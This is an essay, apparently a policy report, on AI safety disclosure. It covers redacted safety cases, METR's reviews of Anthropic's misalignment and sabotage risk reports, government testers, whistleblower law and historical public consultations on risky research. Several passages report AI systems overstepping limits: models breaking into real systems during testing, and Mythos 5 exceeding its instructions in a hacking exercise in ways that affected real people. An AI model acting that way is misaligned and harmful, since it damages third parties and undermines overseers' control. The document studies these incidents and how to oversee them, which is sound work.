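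The European Model Report already contains something similar to a safety case, because the company must justify accepting a model's risks and describe what would undermine that justification. The public summary need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level, so readers may get the conclusion without the argument. A redacted public safety case could keep every claim and remove only the dangerous supporting evidence. Readers could still check whether the conclusion follows from the claims and see which claims they must take on trust, including the central claim if all its evidence were removed.

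Companies sometimes disclose more than the law demands. In November 2026 OpenAI released some pretraining metrics, discussed in Jakub Pachocki's "Perplexity and Intelligence". Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Outsiders can use such figures to follow how fast models are improving, possibly before anyone tests a model for a particular danger. The figures are of very little use for judging whether a model's safeguards work. Rivals can also learn from them, so releasing them to warn the public can speed up the race between companies.

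Neither state law requires figures of this kind. The European code lists descriptions of new scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data or computing power, as an example of what a company should tell the AI Office. The code doesn't require the company to publish them. OpenAI's release is therefore useful, but a company that discloses voluntarily can stop when the figures become embarrassing.

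In interviews for a 2026 study, some AI researchers preferred mandatory reporting to fixed limits. Reporting spares legislators from deciding in advance which ability or how much computing power is too dangerous, a decision that could soon be out of date. But it can prevent harm only if someone is able and willing to act on the reports.

The state laws do slightly more than require reporting, because they let the Attorney General seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. But the developer writes that framework and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Its lawyers also have a reason to prefer vague promises, which are harder to enforce than precise ones. If the developer redacts the level of danger at which it has promised to stop, the public cannot tell whether it has kept that promise.

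## Outside evaluators and employees who report problems

Readers of a redacted document have to guess what the missing parts contain. Delegated inspection can help them by letting a small group see the restricted material and publish a judgement of it. Financial auditors have long done this for shareholders, who never see a company's invoices but can read the auditor's signed opinion. For AI, the inspectors may be private organisations, government institutes or legislators. If they all miss a problem, the company's own employees may be the only people who know about it.

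### What makes an outside judgement credible

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's safety reports since 2025. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also covered what Anthropic planned to remove from the public version.

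In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot publish everything, because some information would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to what Anthropic's risk assessment staff have.

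Anthropic chose METR as an evaluator, and a company that chooses its own evaluator can choose a friendly one. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the independence rules for financial auditors.

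The objection about authority is the strongest of the three. Close ties are hard to avoid while so few people have the necessary expertise, but a law could make an inspector's access permanent. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. However, a bank cannot remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access. METR does have more freedom to publish, because US examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential.

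Someone other than management could also choose the inspector. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request an outside review of the risk report but had not done so. Inspecting several companies together makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which had a right to approve the public text. It was a pilot, though, and METR did not design it to provide robust accountability.

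An inspector that depends on a company's fees also has a reason not to offend it. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should make it easier for METR to risk losing a company's goodwill. The figure alone does not show whether any donors have a stake in an AI company.

The last two conditions are control over the final text and freedom to say that access was inadequate. Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. METR may tell readers that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. If METR were not free to disclose such limits, readers could mistake a shallow inspection for a thorough one.

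Preparing material for an outside evaluator can reveal problems before the evaluator reads it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during testing, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

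Outside evaluators can also leak secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### METR's October review

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the models it had in July posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend.

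The three METR researchers saw only the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. They had agreed to the work before the new terms, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR did not change any conclusion while Anthropic checked the text.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That argument will weaken as models improve. METR put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on all three, claiming that the company's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent much of the harm.

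METR was harsher about the methods, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's approach would detect a higher risk if there were one. The examples left out of the public version had also lowered its opinion of the company's monitoring.

In an earlier review, of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It found that a staff survey offered little evidence about the risk and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

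### What a reader can infer from a verdict

According to the October review, outsiders who saw the full internal report were not alarmed about the July models, but the withheld examples made the monitoring look worse. Readers cannot judge from the review how serious those examples were or whether another expert would interpret them the same way. METR saw no evidence for this review beyond Anthropic's internal report, so it could not rule out that the report had left something out.

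An evaluator's verdict should change a reader's mind less if the evaluator would probably have reached it anyway. In an invented example, a reader is at first 80% confident that a company's monitoring is sound. A strict evaluator approves 90% of sound systems and 10% of unsound ones, while a lenient evaluator approves 98% and 80%.

| Evaluator | Reader's confidence after approval | Reader's confidence after criticism |
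|---|---|---|
| Strict | 97% | 31% |
| Lenient | 83% | 29% |

A lenient evaluator's approval is weak evidence of safety, but its criticism is as damaging as a strict evaluator's. People who suspect METR of being too friendly to Anthropic should therefore discount its agreement that the risk was low, but not its criticism of the monitoring.

Readers would need to rely less on the evaluator's character if they could see the evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for publishing as much of it as possible. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing for herself, thinks the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for simple verification. She says companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove, so evaluators have to make difficult judgements. If evaluators publish their evidence, outside scientists can dispute those judgements,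 companies find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator, and rival developers can copy safety measures that work.

She accepted that redactions and limited staff make full openness impossible. Six weeks later, METR published an assessment that showed how far from full openness an evaluator can be.

### Better access and less public evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between August and October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and interviews with researchers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

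Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as before late 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public cannot check how the team reached its estimate. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

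Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. This reason is commercial, but people who fear a close race between developers would also see it as a safety reason. It is less convincing as a reason to keep the information secret permanently, because training methods go out of date and Anthropic could publish some of the evidence later.

The assessment still showed readers who cannot see the evidence that Anthropic's public report sounded more certain than its private one. As Brinsa points out, the public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate only slightly below double and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated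 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Government testers and legislators

Governments can give an inspector powers that a private evaluator lacks, but the inspector then answers to officials who may have their own reasons to keep the findings secret.

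| Body | How it gets access | Whom it answers to | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Agreements with developers | The Commerce Department | What the administration allows |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreements with developers | The science ministry, whose ministers answer to Parliament | Its findings, within security limits and its agreements |
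| EU AI Office | Legal demands, with fines for refusal | The European Commission, which answers to the European Parliament and EU courts | Conclusions and warnings, without trade secrets |
| US congressional intelligence committees | Classified briefings and subpoenas | Their chamber and the voters | Unclassified reports, and secrets only after a formal vote |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Classified evidence from the agencies | Parliament | Reports from which the prime minister may remove material |

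An evaluator can easily lose permission to publish. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the American center to stop publishing, and the center could hardly refuse its own department. The European office has the most power over companies, but it has to keep much of what it learns confidential.

The British institute has published findings that embarrassed both a developer and itself. In August 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately connected the exercise to the internet, as it usually did at the time, but it has since stopped doing so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out in October alongside a second report from the institute. Anthropic could have stopped cooperating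 in response to the first report, a risk that any tester without legal powers takes when it publishes bad news.

Legislators can question the testers' superiors, and some may see classified material. In the United States, intelligence agencies must keep two congressional committees informed of what they do. The head of the National Security Agency decides which AI models the federal framework covers, so these committees probably have the best claim to oversee that part of the review. However, they are used to overseeing intelligence work and may pay less attention to a small software company that loses access to a model.

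Members of the congressional intelligence committees who learn something alarming can't simply announce it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, warned that the government was interpreting a surveillance law in a way that would shock Americans, but he could not describe the interpretation. Two years later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that officials were collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Wyden's access had kept him better informed but had given voters little they could act on.

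The Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to disclose a secret, and if the president objects, the full Senate decides. In practice, the committee usually negotiates the release instead. After investigating the CIA's treatment of prisoners, it published a summary of about 500 pages in 2014, while the full report of more than 6,700 pages stayed classified. During the investigation, CIA staff improperly searched computers that the committee was using.

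Britain's committee has less control over what it publishes, because the prime minister can require it to leave out material that would harm the agencies' work. By law, the committee must state in each report whether anything has been left out. The process can also be slow. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to the prime minister in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020.

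Ordinary committees receive less secret information but can discuss what they hear. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told a public hearing in September that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done. Painter is president of METR, which had investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. A private evaluator that is free to publish can therefore give legislators evidence that they may share with voters.

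### Protection for employees

Outside evaluators see only what they ask for and what the company thinks to show them. Employees may know that managers cancelled a test or ignored a warning. But employees can lose their jobs for speaking out, and until 2024 OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements that put their shares at risk if they criticised the company.

| Law | Who has protection | Whom they may tell | What they may report |
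|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | The Attorney General, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to investigate | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act |
| EU whistleblower rules | Workers, contractors and former staff, among others | The employer or an authority, and the public in some cases | Breaches of the AI Act |
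| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Federal regulators, Congress, the Attorney General, or people at the company with power to investigate | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or failure to deal with a serious danger from AI |

California protects some employees who report a grave danger even when nobody has broken the law, which matters in a field with few rules. The protection does not cover many others who might notice the danger, such as an engineer who does not work on safety. Other state law protects that engineer for reporting illegal conduct, but a dangerous experiment may be legal. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the person who made the report monthly updates on their response.

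The European rules cover more people but generally protect only reports about breaches of the law. Since August 2026 they have applied to breaches of the AI Act. A worker may go public if an authority has failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley and others introduced in 2025, would fill many of the gaps in California's law and let a dismissed worker seek reinstatement and double back pay.

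A protected report to an authority also reduces the danger of a leak. If the employee is wrong about the risk, they have told only a few officials, who can investigate without publishing an attack method.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later they published a letter denying wrongdoing. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) says they addressed it to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council.

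OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The company gave no further details of what they had done, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press account carried by ABC News.

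Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. The company had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

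The two accounts could both be partly true. A researcher with permission to talk to an evaluator can still share something the company had good reason to protect, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, because neither side has published the messages. Someone independent could read them in confidence and report whether they support OpenAI's claim.

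Whistleblower laws would probably not settle the dispute. None of the three laws in the table lists private evaluators as permitted recipients of a report, and Korbak describes his contact with METR as ordinary work rather than as exposing a violation.

The effect on future inspections may be more serious than the dispute itself. METR's November assessment of Anthropic relied heavily on staff interviews. Employees who fear dismissal for saying too much to an evaluator will say less, and the evaluator may not notice what is missing. The three researchers said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, though they are not neutral witnesses. Before an inspection, a company could reduce this fear by agreeing with the evaluator on what staff may share and who will settle disputes. A law could add approved evaluators to the list of people employees may safely tell.

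### Proving a claim without revealing the model

Cryptography can help check some claims with less trust in either the company or the evaluator. Suppose a developer says that its secret model scored 12% on a test of dangerous knowledge. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which is a short code that works like the hashes Anthropic used for software flaws. The evaluator then sends the test questions, and the developer returns the answers with a zero-knowledge proof that a model matching the code produced them. The evaluator can check this proof without seeing the weights.

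The method works but is slow. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Without the proof, the same run takes a fraction of a second. Frontier models are much larger, and a serious evaluation may need many thousands of runs. Generating proofs has probably become faster since then, but METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic still relied on documents, records and interviews.

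Secure hardware is faster. Some chips, including Nvidia's AI chips since 2023, can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of exactly what they ran. A developer could load its model and an evaluator could load its test questions without either seeing the other's secret. Both would have to trust the chip's maker and whoever guards the machine. Researchers have shown that people with physical access can defeat some of these protections, so a developer that owns the machine is a poor choice to guard it.

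Either method proves only that a certain computation took place. It could confirm a test score, or show that a monitoring program had checked every request in a set of records. It can't show that the test measured the right danger, that the records were complete, or that the company does not use a different model internally. METR came to doubt Anthropic's monitoring by reading examples and judging what they meant, and a proof that the monitor had run would not have resolved those doubts.

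## What happened when the public and affected groups were consulted

An inspector can check whether a company's claims are true, but has no special standing to decide how much danger other people should accept. Decision-makers have sometimes put that question to researchers, residents or the general public.

The best-recorded cases come from biology. Two, at Asilomar in California and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, were about whether scientists should run risky experiments. A dispute over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 was about whether to publish the results. Consultations on AI since 2019 have dealt with both publishing research and releasing models.

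### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces into recombinant DNA. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. It also proposed an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre the following February, while the voluntary pause was still in force.

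Berg took suggestions for participants at Asilomar but drew up the final list himself. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes an audience of about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries, nearly all of them leading molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. The participants heard three and a half days of technical talks and discussed reports from three working groups on possible hazards.

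Most participants agreed that work should resume, with stricter safeguards for riskier experiments, and that some experiments should not go ahead yet. The organisers had written the statement overnight, and participants had one morning to amend it. Stanley Cohen, one of the technique's inventors, protested that he could not support a text without seeing its final wording, but only four or five people voted against it. The next day, a new committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

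The public had no part in the meeting. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, who argued that such decisions "must not be made without public participation" and asked for the pause to continue. Participants never formally discussed the letter. That evening, a panel of lawyers warned the scientists that the public and the government would insist on a say. According to Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH later that year, the warning made the scientists more determined to show that they could settle the matter themselves.

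The organisers also kept the agenda narrow. One of the few non-scientists present brought many of the leaders back to Asilomar 25 years later. He reports in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that they agreed the original meeting had succeeded only because it dealt with safety and little else. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent. Cobb thinks Meselson would have added to the discussion of deliberate misuse, the main reason for restricting AI knowledge today.

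Historians still disagree about the result. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that self-regulation protected scientists' freedom for a while but bred distrust in the long run. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that others remember the meeting as a needless disruption of research. Cambridge residents did not accept the following year that the scientists had settled the question, which supports at least part of Hurlbut's argument.

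### The Cambridge review board, 1976–77

In February 1976 Harvard used the classified advertisements of a local newspaper to announce a public meeting about a new laboratory. The notice mentioned research on animal cells, tumours and viruses but not recombinant DNA, and few people came. Scheffler (2025) recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan in June from a magazine-style cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard". Vellucci, who had quarrelled with the university for years, called public hearings.

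On 7 July the city council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, it covered experiments that needed the two highest of four levels of laboratory containment, P3 and P4. Harvard's new laboratory was to be a P3 facility. The council later extended the moratorium by three months and had a board of residents study the risks in the meantime.

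The city manager, James Sullivan, considered three ways to choose the board and explained in a letter to the council why he rejected two of them (City of Cambridge (1976)). He expected that if he mixed supporters, opponents and neutral residents, the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also thought he would struggle to find scientists who had not already made up their minds, since the dispute had started among scientists. He therefore chose residents from different parts of the city.

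Accounts of the board's size range from seven to nine members. They included a nurse, a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. Cambridge Day reports that none of the members had done biological research. But at least one had a connection to the dispute, as Scheffler describes the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People.

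The board received the NIH's new safety guidelines and material from both sides. It could request laboratory plans and reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and it could hire consultants with Sullivan's approval. None of the material was classified. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* says members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25. They worked much like a jury, and Scheffler reports that they wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt".

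They concluded unanimously that research at the P3 level could go ahead with more safeguards than the NIH required. The council turned their advice into law on 7 February 1977. Dalton reported the next day in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci had first proposed a complete ban and, when that failed, joined the other eight councillors in voting for the ordinance.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) names the board's report as the source of its extra safeguards, so there is no need to guess at the board's influence. Among other things, the ordinance required laboratories to:

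- write a safety manual and train all their staff
- put a technician and an outside resident on their safety committees
- test their modified organisms for resistance to common antibiotics
- investigate and report unusual illnesses among workers

The ordinance banned experiments that needed stricter containment than P3 laboratories could provide. It also created a permanent city committee that could visit laboratories and receive reports of violations from their staff. A laboratory that broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

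In spring 1976, members of Science for the People at MIT surveyed 150 technicians, students and others, and drew attention to poor training and a lack of clean places to eat. The ordinance's rules on training and technicians address similar concerns, but that doesn't prove the board got the ideas from the survey.

Scientists had feared that local rules would drive research away. By 2024, according to Scheffler, about 90 communities in the Boston area had passed rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. He argues that companies came to value the rules because they made public opposition more predictable. Harvard and MIT would have attracted many of these companies anyway, so the rules may explain only part of the area's success. But the history is good evidence that a citizens' board does not necessarily ruin a research industry.

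The board considered the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside its task. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked there at the time, told The Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse. Cambridge residents could reasonably judge the risk from a local laboratory, but a method that terrorists could copy would have endangered people far outside the city, and nobody on the board represented them.

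### The bird flu papers, 2011–12

H5N1 bird flu seldom infects people but often kills those it infects. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. The teams had finished the experiments and sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature* when the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether publication was safe.

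The NSABB read the full manuscripts and in December recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone make the virus. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* explains that this advice was not binding, but the NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back.

The World Health Organization (WHO) called its own technical meeting in February 2012. The two teams presented unpublished data, clarified their findings and then revised their papers. MDedge reports that the WHO's panel supported publishing both in full.

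The NSABB met again behind closed doors on 29 and 30 March. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), its members saw the revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the spread of the virus, and a classified security briefing. They also questioned the researchers, journal editors, and health and security officials. This time they voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

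| Question | The majority | The minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | Probably not, since the mutations did not seem to make a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, since the modified virus seemed to spread between ferrets and to be as dangerous as the natural one |
| Would the paper help health officials? | Yes, they could watch for the mutations in birds and people | Perhaps later, but natural viruses might evolve differently, and existing surveillance could not spot a fast-spreading strain in time |
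| Would withholding it do harm? | Yes, other countries might stop sharing information with the United States | Cooperation mattered, but the benefits of sharing these data would probably come slowly |

Everyone on the board had seen the same restricted evidence, but a third of them still thought publication would be dangerous. They disagreed about both what the experiments showed and how much risk to accept.

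The law may have influenced the board as much as the science did. CTV News reported that if the journals had removed the sensitive details, US export controls would have prevented them from being shared even with health officials who needed them. One member said afterwards that the board would have preferred to stick with redaction. The board, which had to choose between releasing the details to everyone and releasing them to almost nobody, called for a secure way to give such information to people with a legitimate need.

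In April the government accepted the board's advice and told the journals (NIH (2012)). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The board's influence is therefore well documented, but why it changed its mind is less certain, because the papers, the evidence and its understanding of the law had all changed since December.

The consultation came late. The NSABB itself said officials should identify such problems early in a project, well before a manuscript is ready. By the time it first voted, the researchers had already made the viruses, so the board could influence only who else learned how. It heard from foreign experts, but nobody asked poultry farmers or their neighbours in countries where H5N1 was common. These people faced the virus every day and stood to gain most from better surveillance.

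### The Partnership on AI and publication norms

AI researchers began seriously debating whether to publish risky research after OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019. A few weeks later, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, held a dinner with OpenAI. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes how the guests played the review panel of an imaginary company and had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough, such as a system that found software flaws automatically.

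Many guests thought it was easier to prevent harm when designing a project than after finishing it. They also doubted that one organisation could keep a result secret for long, and suggested using review to delay publication while somebody prepared defences.

A short survey after the dinner covered 20 AI researchers, a sample the organisers called "unscientific". The answers fell into three groups:

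- Openness was still the best rule in almost all cases.
- A review before publication could be appropriate.
- Researchers should share risky work within trusted groups.

The organisers did not say how many people were in each group, and 20 people cannot represent a whole field. The respondents did agree that any restrictions on publication should follow common standards instead of a separate process at each organisation. Common standards would also make it less likely that one optimistic laboratory publishes what all the others withhold.

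The Partnership then widened the discussion by holding two public meetings with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian nonprofit, on 13 and 20 May 2020. The Institute's *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) made six recommendations based on these meetings and its staff's analysis. They included tools for making publication decisions, a network of peers to consult, statements of a paper's broader impact, and changes to peer review. The Institute also considered the danger that tighter norms would create a "black market" for AI research.

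The Partnership on AI later published a white paper with six recommendations of its own for researchers, research managers, and conferences and journals. The Partnership says the paper drew on people from across the AI research community. The public meetings may well have influenced the paper, but this is inferred from the timing and the overlap in subject. One of the Institute's proposals was already becoming normal practice, because NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had announced before the meetings that it would require impact statements.

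None of these discussions was tied to a real decision. OpenAI had already chosen to withhold GPT-2 before the dinner, and there is no evidence that the guests affected its later releases. The guests also worked with invented cases, so the exercise could show which considerations they thought relevant but not how they would judge an actual dangerous result. The Partnership has suggested a pool of expert advisers, including members of affected communities, to review real cases under confidentiality agreements.

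### The US consultation on open model weights, 2024

An executive order from President Biden required the Commerce Department to advise him on open-weight models. The department gave the job to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which opened a 30-day public comment period in February 2024. NTIA asked about the benefits and risks of open weights, their effects on competition, equity and national security, and what the government should do.

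NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments and held two public events with policy and technology experts. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362, but the agency's own count is probably more reliable. Companies, universities and nonprofits all took part. The Initiative joined a letter drafted by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, and also sent its own. Commenters relied on the published questions and what they already knew, because the agency gave them no restricted test results.

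The report came out at the end of July. In NTIA's *Recommendations*, the agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and too little to rule out restrictions in future. It wanted the government to:

1. collect evidence about what open and closed models can do
2. compare that evidence with thresholds set in advance for each risk
3. act if the added risks clearly outweighed the benefits

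The agency proposed measuring the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. A restriction on open weights would work best during that period.

The government imposed no general restriction on open weights, and its short-lived export rule of January 2025 exempted them. Both decisions fit the agency's advice, but officials may have had other reasons. It is also unclear how much the comments shaped that advice. The agency had promised that they would "help inform" its report, but this reveals little about which ones mattered. Researchers from Stanford and Princeton were among the commenters, and the agency considered marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues at those universities had recommended. That is a plausible sign of influence, though the idea was already widely known.

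A 30-day call for technical comments favours organisations with staff to answer it. A hospital administrator worried about break-ins could have responded, but only after hearing about the consultation and learning what model weights were. The government also sets the terms of such a consultation and can ignore every comment, whereas the Cambridge council had to vote in public on the board's proposals before it could settle the moratorium.

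### The drafting of the EU code, 2024–25

Drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out what companies disclose to regulators, involved far more participants. The European Commission's AI Office asked for written views in summer 2024 and received about 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics, campaign groups and copyright holders, then joined a drafting process that began on 30 September. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs ran four working groups and wrote the text.

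The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each, allowing about two weeks for the first. Because the drafts were public, outsiders could see how the rules changed, which was impossible with the unpublished US framework. However, participants in Europe were commenting on rules, so they did not need to see dangerous research or confidential test results.

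The main complaint was unequal access. Companies that build general-purpose models had separate workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that the code would apply mainly to them. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in April 2025 that this gave large technology companies a privileged position. Civil society groups mostly took part in large online meetings, where participants voted on which questions the chairs should answer.

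Developers know how they test their models, and they won't discuss security weaknesses in front of a thousand people, some of whom work for rivals. These are good reasons to meet them privately about technical details, but much weaker reasons to meet them privately about which harms the rules should cover.

Earlier drafts of the code required companies to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft made this optional, and campaign groups objected. The final code, published in July 2025, kept the short list of mandatory risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies still had to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

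Large developers generally preferred the narrower list, so their extra access could explain the change. The chairs may also have thought discrimination fit poorly in a category reserved for large-scale risks from the most advanced models. The published drafts don't show whose arguments led to the change.

### A workshop on openness and a forum at the United Nations

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that tried to bring out disagreement without settling it. Of the 75 people who registered, 41 worked at universities, 15 at nonprofits, 11 in industry, seven in government and one at a foundation. Most were based in the United States, though a few came from countries such as Brazil, Mexico and Nigeria. The organisers invited people with relevant expertise or experience, so the group did not represent the general public.

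The participants worked in groups of seven to nine. They described the world they hoped for in ten years, then proposed actions and research that might lead to it. The organisers showed them no restricted material and did not ask for a consensus, because seeking one can silence minority views.

People agreed on broad aims such as shared prosperity and democratic control of AI. They diverged when they turned these aims into proposals, and Smith and colleagues identify four tensions:

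| Tension | One view | The other view |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Openness is good in itself | Openness is good when it helps people |
| Priority | Release more models and data | Make sure people can actually use them |
| Obligation | Openness should be compulsory | Openness should have exceptions |
| Sufficiency | Openness will spread power by itself | It depends on who builds and governs the systems |

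One group proposed both that openness be "compulsory" and that systems be "closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities." Other proposals would have shielded developers of open models from penalties and held developers liable for foreseeable harm.

Smith and colleagues found most of these tensions by comparing written proposals. Participants rarely argued openly, so the table shows mainly ideas that are hard to combine, rather than opposing camps. The researcher who led the analysis also helped run the workshop, which makes the interpretation less independent.

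Governments and companies usually justify secrecy as protection against attackers. Workshop participants also wanted exceptions to openness to protect privacy, consent and cultural knowledge that a community might not want to share. A restriction designed only by security experts would probably miss those concerns. The workshop produced a list of actions and research questions, but no authority had promised to act on it, and no decision has been traced to it.

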